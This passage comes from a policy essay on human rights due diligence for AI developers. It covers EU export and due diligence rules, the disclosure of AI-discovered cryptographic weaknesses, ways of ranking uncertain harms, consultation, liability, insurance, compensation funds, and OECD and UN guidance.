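The directive also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of products subject to export controls once a government has authorised the export. A company that sells spyware abroad under an export licence therefore has no duty under the directive to examine how its distributors handle the product. That assessment falls largely to the licensing authority, which may have diplomatic or military reasons to approve a sale.

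Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, an exporter must notify the authorities if its due diligence reveals that an unlisted surveillance product is intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The authorities then decide whether to require a licence. But the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance. It would probably not cover a general-purpose model that turns out to be good at analysing intercepted messages, because its developer designed it for many other uses.

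Some frontier developers will clearly fall within the due diligence directive. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns far more in the EU than the threshold of €1.5 billion a year for non-EU companies. Whether the directive covers OpenAI and Anthropic will depend on their EU sales in the years before it applies. A US company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover would cross the threshold if it earned more than 7.5% of that in the EU. A European developer with the same turnover but only 3,000 employees would not be covered.

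Turnover is also a poor guide to how much harm a model might do. A company that gives its weights away may earn very little in Europe, even if many people there use its model. The directive could therefore miss the developers with the least leverage after release. Even for the developers it covers, it largely leaves out what their customers do.

### The attack on structured lattices

In November 2026 Anthropic published a result that is hard to fit into the ordinary categories of involvement, because people could misuse it without using a model. Unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack *structured lattices*, mathematical objects that protect data against future quantum computers. ML-KEM, a US standard based on them, lets two computers agree on a secret key. Another, ML-DSA, provides digital signatures, which can show that a software update comes from its maker.

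The discovery is about how quickly an attacker's work grows as the lattice gets larger. In a simplified comparison, one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes n raised to the power log₂ n, where n is the size of each building block in the lattice. Doubling n from 256 to 512 increases the first from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹², but the second only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The Claude attack's work grows in the second way, called *quasi-polynomial*, but the attack takes vastly more steps than the simplified formula gives. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The standards also keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks, so the fact that the attack's work grows slowly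 with n does not directly make the attack practical.

Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the result does not break lattice-based cryptography, and the US standards agency NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. But CIRG expects someone to improve the attack in the near future, and does not know whether this will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

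If it does, an attacker with a large quantum computer could read private messages or forge software updates. The people with the most to lose would be those whose secrets stay dangerous for decades, such as a journalist's sources or refugees whose relatives still live under the government they fled. Some of the harm could begin before such a computer exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

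The wrongdoer would probably be a foreign government or criminal group that had read Anthropic's paper and improved the method. It would not need to be Anthropic's customer, so no business relationship would directly link Anthropic to the harm. Anthropic would have contributed to the harm only if publishing the paper had substantially helped the attacker. On present evidence it has not, because the published attack performs worse than those already known. A large improvement to the method could change that, and Anthropic cannot withdraw a paper from circulation after publishing it, just as it could not withdraw released model weights.

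The company also could not easily claim that such a result was unforeseen. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how researchers used an earlier model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. By November, the ability to find new attacks on this kind of cryptography was at least anticipated, even though nobody knew which attack would come next.

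According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic sent drafts of its papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later. This was close to what due diligence would require. The company could not consult everyone who uses encryption, but the Guiding Principles accept consulting independent experts instead. Publication let other researchers check the danger and gave users a reason to prepare. Three accompanying papers increased confidence in a slower kind of lattice cryptography, so the same ability also helped defenders. The Principles did not require Anthropic to show the drafts to a government, although the agencies that set standards needed to know.

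Anthropic and OpenAI were much more secretive about another set of discoveries. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new standards. The companies reported them to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They will not publish their methods and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

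Secrecy is easier to justify for these weaknesses because attackers might learn a published method before people could replace the vulnerable systems. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but that could change if the details became public. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's communications about its human rights risks should not endanger the people affected. Due diligence would therefore probably have required some limits on publication, but not permanent secrecy.

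The consultation with the US government is harder to assess. The NSA helps protect American systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and it could use an unrepaired weakness to read people's messages. There is no public evidence that it has done so with these findings. Even so, a company doing due diligence would treat a government that receives such information as a possible source of harm. It would ask what the agency may do with the findings and how people in other countries will learn that they need protection. The joint statement mentions consultation only with the US government and addresses neither question.

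VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government also asked the companies to pause this research, but could not establish whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Due diligence does not automatically favour either position. The companies' argument is good if they can keep the findings safe, but much weaker if someone could steal them before defenders fix the weaknesses. They say they have tightened security around their most capable models, but outsiders would need to check this.

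The case also shows a mistake in the second premise. Neither company can influence an unknown attacker, but both can help protect the people the attacker might harm. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and they support the government's call for everyone else to move faster. Due diligence would also require them to consider those who cannot move quickly, but the joint statement contains no plan for these people. For example, a small clinic may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, and its patients' records could remain exposed long after Anthropic and OpenAI have protected their own systems.

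## Ranking, consultation and remedy when the odds and the victims are unknown

The sceptic's third premise is that a company can do due diligence only if it can rank harms and consult and compensate the people affected. When patients' records stay exposed on an old scanner, nobody knows how likely it is that someone will break the encryption, which patients would suffer, or how to make up for a diagnosis becoming public. But a company that cannot meet one of these three requirements may still meet the others.

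### Grave but unlikely harms

Under the United Nations interpretive guide, a company that cannot address every harm at once should not put off a severe one merely because it is unlikely. It should mainly consider whether the harm could be remedied later. A developer can wait a while to address the risk of wrongly locking customers out of their accounts, because it can restore the accounts, but it should not wait if its model might reveal a woman's address to a violent former husband. Money counts as a remedy only if it restores people to their earlier position, so a fatal harm is always irremediable.

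The OECD gives companies more freedom. Its AI guidance discusses a system with one risk that is unlikely but very severe and another that is very likely but milder. Under the guidance, the developer should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". The OECD also encourages companies to discuss their priorities with the people affected and publish their reasons. This approach is realistic, but it leaves the choice to a company that may find one of the two risks much cheaper to fix.

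For a planned use, a company can often measure the odds. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) propose measuring how often a model produces harmful output in a particular task, how bad that output is, and how often people use the model for the task. They tried the method on five language models that wrote news about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. Frequency of use matters because a rare error can still hurt many people. If a model makes a harmful error in one message in 10,000 and handles 5 million messages a day, it makes 500 such errors daily.

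The method has to start from a concrete use, so it cannot score an ability that no model has. Raman and colleagues also leave remediability out of their measurements and consider it separately, because it depends on the organisation using the model.

### Two harms and one budget

Suppose a developer can work on preventing only one of two harms this year. Harm A would kill 1,000 people, and staff put its probability at 20 to 40%. Harm B would kill a million people, and staff put its probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

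Multiplying deaths by probability gives the expected number of deaths. For A this is between 200 (1,000 × 0.2) and 400 (1,000 × 0.4). For B it is between 10 and 1,000, so the ranking depends on where B's figure falls in that range.

| Probability of B | Expected deaths from B | Which harm is larger? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | A |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | A |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | A, unless A is at the bottom of its range |
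| 1 in 2,500 | 400 | B, unless A is at the top of its range |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | B |

Averaging the probabilities in B's range doesn't settle whether A or B ranks first. If every probability in the range is equally plausible, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which gives 505 expected deaths, more than the 300 at the middle of A's range. But if staff think in factors of ten and spread their guesses evenly on that scale, so that the true figure is as likely to lie below 1 in 10,000 as above it, the average is about 1 in 4,650. That gives 215 deaths and puts A first. Both assumptions are reasonable, and neither rests on any evidence about B.

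### Three ways to choose

The developer could put severity first, as the United Nations guide recommends. It would then start with B, which would kill a thousand times as many people as A. This rule doesn't require odds, and it stops a company from dismissing a grave danger by assigning it a low probability. But someone can nearly always imagine something worse. A third harm with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a billion people would come before both A and B, although its expected toll is a thousandth of one death.

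Addressing the most severe harm first can also delay help for people who are already suffering. Under the guide, a company should turn to the next harm once it has addressed the most severe one, but it is hard to tell when a danger like B has been addressed. The company might therefore never get to the harm suffered by patients whose urgent messages end up in the slow queue.

Critics have made a similar complaint about AI safety in general. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that its focus on hypothetical dangers drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested a version of this worry in experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about AI catastrophes made participants more concerned about catastrophes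 but no less concerned about immediate harms. That is reassuring about public opinion, but a safety budget is limited, so money spent on hypothetical harms can't be spent on immediate ones.

Expected harm is a better guide when the odds are reasonably well known. It gives the one-in-a-trillion disaster almost no weight, and it counts 20 certain deaths as 20. Its weakness is that whoever chooses the probability estimate largely determines the ranking. If the developer could deal with A by adding a filter but would have to delay a release to deal with B, it has a motive to believe that B's probability is 1 in 100,000. Raising B's probability fivefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, would move it from well below A to above it. The experts who estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic raised their median figure by the same factor when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists.

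Fixed thresholds, like those frontier developers use, remove the need to compare harms. Any harm above a certain size needs safeguards if there is a plausible route to it. If two harms qualify, the developer must find the money for both or wait. The main attraction of this approach is that it treats the budget as something the company can change.

However, the outcome then depends on the threshold. Both harms exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so it would include B but might exclude A, even if A were almost certain. Most of the harm AI does today falls below both thresholds.

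Thresholds are best for harms that nobody could undo, and ranking by expected harm is best where a company has data. Neither rule protects people whom a product is already hurting, so a company should give them a budget of their own. The size of that budget would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could see it and argue about it.

The developer should compare precautions as well as harms. Suppose one measure would cut A's probability by a tenth, saving between 20 and 40 expected lives, and another would halve B's, saving between 5 and 500. It is still uncertain which would save more, but a third measure, such as keeping the model on the developer's own computers, might reduce both dangers at once. The sceptic is therefore wrong that a company needs odds to set priorities. Without them, though, the order depends heavily on value judgements, and the people at risk have a good claim to help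 make those judgements.

### Consultation and consent

People at risk often know things a company does not. The villagers below the dye works know which households drink from the river in a dry summer. They can also explain how bad a harm would be for them, which an outsider may misjudge. The United Nations guide therefore advises companies to consult people at risk when ranking harms, and to find out what injured people would regard as an effective remedy. The OECD suggests letting some of those affected take part in or review tests of an AI system. The hospital group could easily do this by inviting patients who write in a second language to try the message sorter.

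*Free, prior and informed consent* gives people more power than consultation, which leaves the decision to the company. Consent is free if nobody has used threats or pressure, prior if people have time to decide before the project starts, and informed if they understand what the project would do. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, calls on states to consult indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their lands. It also forbids relocating them without consent. Lawyers disagree about how far these provisions amount to a veto. But a community that can credibly refuse a project can bargain over it, which the owners of the Juukan Gorge shelters could not do effectively under state law.

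Consent is workable for many of the inputs to a model, because the people concerned already exist and can be found before training begins. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition and turned down an American company that wanted to buy them. The speakers' community thus kept control over uses that nobody had yet planned.

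Consent is much harder to get for a model's effects than for a local factory's. A village can decide by its own procedures whether to accept a dye works, but a model that might help cause an epidemic puts almost everyone at risk. If each person had a veto, no developer could release anything. A majority vote would be more practical, but the people who lost it would not have consented.

People also cannot give informed consent to an ability that nobody knows about. A patient who agreed to let software look for fractures did not agree to let it detect ethnic origin. Once the ability was discovered, the hospital could explain it and ask for consent again. This would protect the patient's later scans but not those the insurer had already used.

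### Speaking for people nobody can name

A company can consult people before it knows exactly who might be harmed. The developer of the speech model could not have known before release which debtors would receive false calls. But if it had foreseen that callers might impersonate relatives, it could have spoken to debt advisers, fraud victims and charities that help older people. The OECD accepts experts, civil society groups, trade unions and human rights defenders as substitutes for the people affected.

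These substitutes are good at different things. A virologist can explain how an epidemic might start, but has no special authority on how much risk other people should bear. A debt charity knows how collectors behave and how frightening calls affect families, but it is unelected and may concentrate on the problems its donors care about. Small groups also have little time to study a new model for each company that asks, so a developer that wants useful advice should pay them without controlling what they publish.

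When a harm could affect anyone, a random sample of the public is a good substitute for the unknown victims, because its members face much the same risk as everyone else. Governments have used citizens' panels chosen this way for questions such as abortion and climate policy. The members usually hear evidence from experts, discuss it for several days and make recommendations.

A random panel is less reliable if the harm would fall on a minority. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a panel of 100 will include two of its members on average, and about 13% of such panels will include none. The organisers can reserve seats for the group only if they know it is at risk. Nobody knew that the patients in the X-ray example were at risk until the researcher made the discovery.

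AI companies have tried asking the public on a larger scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The participants voted on one another's proposals and added their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting document matched Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories and did equally well in language and mathematics.

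This shows that a developer can turn public input into a working model without making it less capable. The exercise was less successful as a substitute for consulting people at risk. All the participants lived in the United States, and Anthropic had chosen the subject, asking how a chatbot should behave and not whether to build a more powerful one. The organisers also left out proposals that divided the participants, such as putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Looking for agreement is sensible when writing rules for everyone, but it can exclude a protection that matters greatly to a few people and that most others dislike.

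In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its models' behaviour, and changed some of its rules where participants disagreed with the company. Again, the participants could influence the rules but not stop a release.

Some of the people a model could harm have not been born. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba tried a way of representing future residents in its planning. Some groups of residents discussed the town's plans as themselves, while others were asked to imagine living in 2060 and speak for the people of that time. The groups speaking for 2060 were more willing to take on slow and difficult projects. People can apparently argue for the interests of others if someone gives them that job, but the residents of 2060 cannot correct their mistakes.

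Consultation by proxy can therefore give a company facts, objections and a sense of what people value, but not anyone's consent, and developers should not describe it as consent. It also works much better for anticipated capabilities than for unanticipated ones, because a panel needs something specific to discuss.

### When complaint procedures fail

Principle 22 sets out the duty of remedy, and under Principle 29 companies should set up or join a complaint procedure that affected people can use directly. Principle 30 extends this to industry bodies and other joint initiatives that set human rights standards, and Principle 31 lists the qualities of a good procedure. People should trust it, know that it exists, get help using it, and have a rough idea how long each stage will take. The company should also learn from the complaints.

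This part of the Principles suits unexpected harms fairly well. Under the United Nations guide, people can complain before a problem amounts to a human rights abuse. A patient who noticed something odd about an insurer's prices, for example, could complain without knowing what the X-ray model had done. The guide also recommends procedures that cover every area of a company's operations, because a company that prepares only for particular accidents has no clear process when "a less foreseeable impact occurs".

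But most patients would never notice. Suppose the insurer charges 50,000 people an extra £40 a year because of what it found in their scans. Together they lose £2 million a year, but none of them can see what the others pay, and few would complain about £40. The developer might also honestly deny that its model was involved. Under the guide, a company that disputes its role need not provide a remedy until a court or similar body orders it to. Meanwhile, the developer's complaints register would be empty. The guide warns companies not to treat a fall in complaints as proof of success, since people may have lost trust in the procedure.

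Even victims who know that something is wrong may be unable to prove what caused it. If a health chatbot's bad advice raises the rate of a kidney disease from 10 to 12 cases per 1,000 users, two of the 12 patients would have stayed healthy without the chatbot, but no doctor can tell which two. Each patient therefore has a one-in-six chance of being a victim. Courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 12 would lose and the developer would pay nothing. A fairer rule would give each patient a sixth of full compensation, but that still requires a good estimate of the normal rate of the disease.

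A complaint procedure is least useful when the harm is irreversible. Bereaved families can receive money, an apology and a promise that the company will prevent a repetition, but these do not undo the deaths. Due diligence for such harms therefore has to rely mainly on prevention.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power offers a precedent for compensating victims of an accident that might cost more than its operator can pay. In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only part of the loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how the United States and the later international conventions made operators *strictly liable*, meaning victims don't have to prove carelessness.

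The conventions also direct all claims to the operator, so a farmer with contaminated land doesn't have to work out whether a valve maker or a maintenance firm was to blame. The operator is liable even if a terrorist attack causes the accident. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states jointly, for a total of at least €1.5 billion.

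That would have fallen far short for Fukushima, where the plant's owner has paid more than ¥10 trillion (tens of billions of euros) in compensation, and could do so only with financial support arranged by the Japanese government. The American system now provides about $16 billion, mostly from a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after a serious accident. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on liability does not limit the damage.

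Time limits are another weakness. Property claims under the Paris Convention generally expire after ten years. Injury claims expire after thirty in countries that apply its 2004 revision, which is long enough for most cancers to appear. An AI developer's victims might need more than ten years just to discover that a model had affected them. People whose encrypted messages are stolen now and decrypted years later by a quantum computer would face a similar delay.

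*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for those events, and developers would have to carry insurance. One argument for compulsory insurance is that the companies most willing to race ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger. Premiums would make them pay now for a distant risk that they could otherwise dismiss.

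Directing every claim to the developer would sometimes be hard to justify. When states negotiated the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected to directing all claims to the nuclear operator, partly because this protects negligent suppliers. If all claims over the speech model went to its developer, the debt collection firm would pay its victims nothing. A rule limited to catastrophes, as Trout proposes, would avoid this for ordinary misuse, but it would still protect a customer whose recklessness led to a disaster. Tran adds that nuclear operators are large companies with one obvious site, whereas a harmful AI product may combine the work of several firms, some too small to pay.

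Strict liability also doesn't help victims prove causation. People near a damaged reactor can at least identify it as the likely source of their harm, but the 12 kidney patients would still have the same difficulty proving what caused theirs.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers already cover some ordinary AI failures. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the combinations, and 53% of these positions offered cover. False statements by chatbots and copyright breaches were among the threats most widely covered. The researchers coded what insurers advertise, so claimants may get less than these figures suggest. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to their general liability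 policies.

The researchers found no public product that covers one model's failure across many policyholders at once. The reason is that all the policyholders could claim in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the hospitals use the same model and the only danger is a shared flaw, there may be no claims for decades and then 10,000 in one year. This danger is realistic because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

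Insurance doesn't remove the uncertainty about Harm B either. If the earlier odds are yearly and the developer buys $200 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected loss would be between $2 million and $200 million a year. An insurer that didn't know the right figure would probably charge near the top of that range or refuse to sell the cover.

An insurance policy can also make a developer less careful, since someone else will pay for an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that the case for compulsory insurance depends on insurers preventing more harm, through inspections, safety research and policy conditions, than their coverage encourages. This is uncertain, because insurers competing for customers may underprice the risk or, as many factory auditors did, accept box-ticking.

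Trout proposes requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to want the others inspected. The American nuclear industry has a body that inspects plants in this way. After one utility ignored warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The assessors now working inside AI companies have no comparable backing from other developers. Trout works for an AI insurer and has an interest in the conclusion, but the nuclear example is good evidence that mutual insurance can support strict inspection.

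For the most extreme losses, Trout and colleagues recommend adding government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Investors need to know which events would trigger a loss, so a bond's wording could exclude an unanticipated capability. An insurance policy that covers all injuries except those it names would be more useful to victims but cost more.

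### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay victims without first deciding who was careless. Since 1988 the United States has run one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. A published table lists recognised injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. If a patient's injury matches the table, the fund generally presumes that the vaccine caused it. Patients with other injuries can still claim but have to prove the cause.

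An AI fund with a similar table would help victims of familiar failures, such as a false accusation by a chatbot, and its administrators could add entries as researchers discovered new abilities. People harmed by an ability nobody had known about would at first have the harder task. But unlike the families of Rana Plaza's victims, they could apply to a fund that already had money. The fund could also pay each of the 12 kidney patients a sixth of full compensation without waiting for courts to change their rules, and it could use billing records to refund the insurer's 50,000 customers even if they had never complained.

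Tran raises an objection to using public money for such a fund. Governments supported vaccine funds because vaccination protects everyone, but AI developers mostly work for profit, so taxpayers would bear the losses while shareholders kept the gains. A levy on developers largely answers that objection. Unknown odds make the levy hard to set, but a fund can start with a modest charge and raise it as claims arrive, as long as the first claims are small.

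Harm B would overwhelm any such arrangement. If a fund or insurer paid $200 billion after a million deaths, each family would receive $200,000, and nothing would be left for survivors' medical care or lost work. Governments would have to pay most of the remaining cost, probably during an emergency.

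## Due diligence rules written for AI, and a combined procedure

No fund could compensate for a million deaths, so the most important rules for such harms are those a company can follow before it builds anything. Since 2023, several public bodies have published due diligence guidance or rules for AI. Most of these start from a system whose purpose is already set, so they suit the hospital's message sorter much better than a model that has not yet been trained.

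### Assessments that begin with a known use

In November 2024 a Council of Europe committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If the hospital group used it, staff would begin with a context-based risk analysis, asking what the sorter is for, how its supplier built it and where the hospitals will use it. The answers would help them decide how much further work is needed and whether AI is suitable for the job. They would then consult patients and nurses, and estimate how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm is. They would plan how to reduce the harms and give patients access to a remedy, and repeat the work whenever the system or its surroundings changed.

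HUDERIA is not binding, but the EU's AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* for many of the systems it classes as high-risk. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm those people, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must also report the results to a regulator.

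Both methods cover planned uses, so they give a developer little to do before training, when there are no hospitals or patients to describe. However, the EU assessment could help with the X-ray example. The ability to detect ethnic origin surprised the model's maker, but the insurer would know what it wanted from the scans. If it fed them into an AI system that set health insurance prices, it would have to assess the effect on patients before it began. The assessment can therefore cover a capability that the developer did not anticipate, if another company plans to use it. But the insurer would be reporting on its own discrimination, so the patients would depend on a regulator who read the report sceptically.

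The UN human rights office published a report on due diligence for AI on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The report went to the Human Rights Council and mainly concerns the duties of states. *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, lists recommendations that states require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use. Regulators should also be able to order audits of high-risk systems, which the assessors now working inside AI companies cannot do.

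The UN office also wants due diligence to detect cumulative harm. Suppose a welfare office, a bank and a letting agency all use software built on the same model, which slightly underrates people with irregular incomes. If each assesses only its own software, it might find a small effect and miss that one family has lost its benefits, its loan and its flat.

If a state cannot effectively reduce the risks, the office recommends that it not deploy the system or that it prohibit the use. The areas of greatest concern are policing, borders, welfare and the military. This precautionary rule applies to particular uses, so it would give a government a reason not to buy an AI system for its border guards but would not help a developer decide whether to train the underlying model.

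Due diligence should nevertheless start with design and training data, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference* reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has urged national human rights institutions to press for compulsory due diligence in design, development and deployment. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, covers design, development and regulators' testing before sale in its chapter on problems with existing protections.

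### Lists of rights, and stories about the future

A developer that doesn't know how its AI will be used can start from people's rights instead. In 2023 the B-Tech Project, the UN human rights office's programme on technology companies, published a taxonomy of generative AI risks. It groups possible harms by the rights they affect, such as privacy, work and freedom of expression.

This order has an advantage over a list of dangerous capabilities, because the ways of harming people change much faster than what needs protecting. Nobody had thought of fracture software that detects ethnic origin, but privacy and equality were already in the taxonomy. An assessor who asked how a model trained on medical images might reveal something private could have come close to the problem. The taxonomy is most useful for planned uses and anticipated capabilities. It can occasionally lead someone to an ability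 that nobody has described, but it doesn't tell the assessor which test to run.

BSR's 2018 working paper proposed adding scenario methods to due diligence. The oil company Shell made these methods famous in the early 1970s, when, before the 1973 crisis, its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices. In a common version, planners choose two important factors that nobody can predict and combine two possible outcomes of each to produce four futures. They write a short account of each future, ask who would be hurt in it, and look for precautions that would help in more than one.

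Scenarios suit anticipated capabilities because planners can use them without knowing how likely each one is. But extra detail can make a scenario more convincing even as it makes it less likely. If a scenario needs four independent events, each with a 70% chance, it has only a 24% chance of happening. A developer should therefore use scenarios to find precautions, not to rank dangers. Scenarios also miss capabilities that the planners don't think of.

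In 2025 BSR assessed the human rights effects of generative AI across the industry, from suppliers to the people who use the finished products. A developer could use this assessment as a starting list of risks for its own planned uses, much as a clothing brand uses the OECD's table of sector risks. The assessment is less useful for a model whose abilities go well beyond those of the products BSR examined.

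### What the OECD asks of developers

The OECD's guidance on responsible AI covers more of a model's life than any of these. The OECD published it on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is voluntary and applies to businesses that supply data, computing power or money for AI, as well as to developers and users. An investor in a frontier developer should therefore carry out due diligence too, and could ask about the next model before the developer has the money to train it.

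The OECD tells developers to consider harms that can occur before release, such as theft of the model or misuse by the company's own staff. If a developer is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale, it could train a smaller or weaker one. It should then consider releasing the model gradually as evidence about the risks emerges.

A developer should also have a response plan before release. The plan could set out which events would lead the company to restrict the model, who would decide, and how binding the plan is. If severe harm is occurring, or significant harm is "imminent", the developer should stop both development and deployment until it can manage the risks sufficiently. The OECD wants a high bar for reinstating a suspended model that has proved capable of harm, and accepts that reinstatement may be impossible in extreme cases.

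This advice at least partly covers all three kinds of unbuilt capability. Training in smaller steps and releasing gradually can limit the damage from an ability even if nobody has described it. Tracking comes closest to searching for such abilities, because the OECD asks companies to check whether earlier assessments overlooked any risks and to include those risks in future.

The main weakness is that much of the advice is optional and imprecise. For example, a developer "could consider" a smaller model. Nobody has defined "imminent", so a developer that expects a dangerous ability within a year could argue that the harm is still too far off to require it to stop. The OECD suggests that companies set their own thresholds for tolerable risk, but doesn't propose any. Frontier safety frameworks are stronger on this point, because a test result can trigger a decision.

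The OECD refused to fix a list of risks because it wanted its guidance to stay current, and this decision has drawn the most criticism. Petterson reports that the trade union body TUAC objected to the lack of concrete recommendations on specific risks, such as violations of workers' rights. OECD Watch, which had already complained about the shortage of examples, also criticised the OECD for failing to address the use of AI by repressive governments.

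The complaint about governments is fair as a matter of emphasis, though the OECD does advise companies to avoid the use of their systems to repress peaceful protest, and to consider staying out of places where they cannot respect human rights. The complaint about lists is stronger. A company could easily overlook a known harm that the guidance doesn't mention, and a list of examples need not limit which harms companies look for. In its table for the garment industry, the OECD names the common harms and warns that there are others. It could publish a similar table for AI, with a date and a timetable for revision. The OECD has also announced an online tool to help companies understand AI risks, which it plans to update as research appears, so the tool may yet supply the missing examples.

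OECD Watch also wanted the OECD to explain where other AI standards fall short, especially on consultation and remedy. The OECD's cross-reference tables show the gap on remedy. The table on identifying harm has 18 entries for other frameworks and laws, while the table on remedy has seven. The count is only a rough guide, since HUDERIA deals with access to remedies but appears in a different table.

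### Has any developer done this before training?

No frontier developer appears to have published a human rights impact assessment that it completed before training a model. Developers do test models during training, but those tests cover the catastrophic capabilities named in their safety frameworks. A developer may have done a rights assessment privately, as mining companies often do, but outsiders cannot check whether a private assessment changed anything.

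The nearest public examples concern products with a known use. In 2019 BSR assessed a Google service that recognises celebrities in films and photographs. Google limited the service to media and entertainment customers and to a fixed list of famous people, who could ask to be left out. This was sensible due diligence, because the same technology could have let a stalker or a police force identify anyone. But Google knew what the service would do and roughly who would want it, so the example does not show that anyone can do the same for a general-purpose model before training.

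### A procedure for a model nine months away

Suppose a developer plans to start training a general-purpose model in nine months. It hopes the model will work on a computer for days without help and hold phone conversations in a natural voice. No existing method is enough on its own, but the developer could combine them. The figures that follow are illustrative.

| Step | When | Where the idea comes from |
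|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and a baseline | Nine to six months before training | Business planning; mining |
| Thresholds with named people at risk | Six to three months before | Frontier safety frameworks; human rights due diligence |
| Remedy fund | Before training starts | Nuclear and vaccine compensation |
| Checkpoints | During training | Frontier safety frameworks; OECD guidance |
| Outside inspection | From three months before training | Bangladesh Accord; Gujarat audit trial |
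| Conditions on release | After training | OECD guidance; surveillance cases |
| Monitoring and complaints | As long as anyone uses the model | UN Guiding Principles; mining |

**Scenarios and a baseline.** The planners choose two uncertainties: how long the model will be able to work without supervision, and whether the developer will sell it to anyone or only to customers it has checked. Together these give four possible futures. In one, the model can work alone for weeks and anyone can use it. One criminal makes thousands of calls at once, each in the voice of a bank clerk and adapted to the person who answers. In another, the model can work alone for just as long, but only checked customers can use it. A local council uses it to handle housing applications, and after a while nobody reads its decisions.

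A limit on how much one account can do at once would reduce the harm in the first future, and a record that customers cannot delete would help in both futures. The developer can start on these precautions immediately, without knowing which future will occur.

The developer should also collect a baseline before release, as mining companies do with river water. Suppose 20,000 people a year in one country lose money to callers pretending to be from a bank. Chance alone would usually move that total by no more than a few hundred, so a rise of 2,000 after the model's release would stand out. The rise might have another cause, but the developer would know to investigate it.

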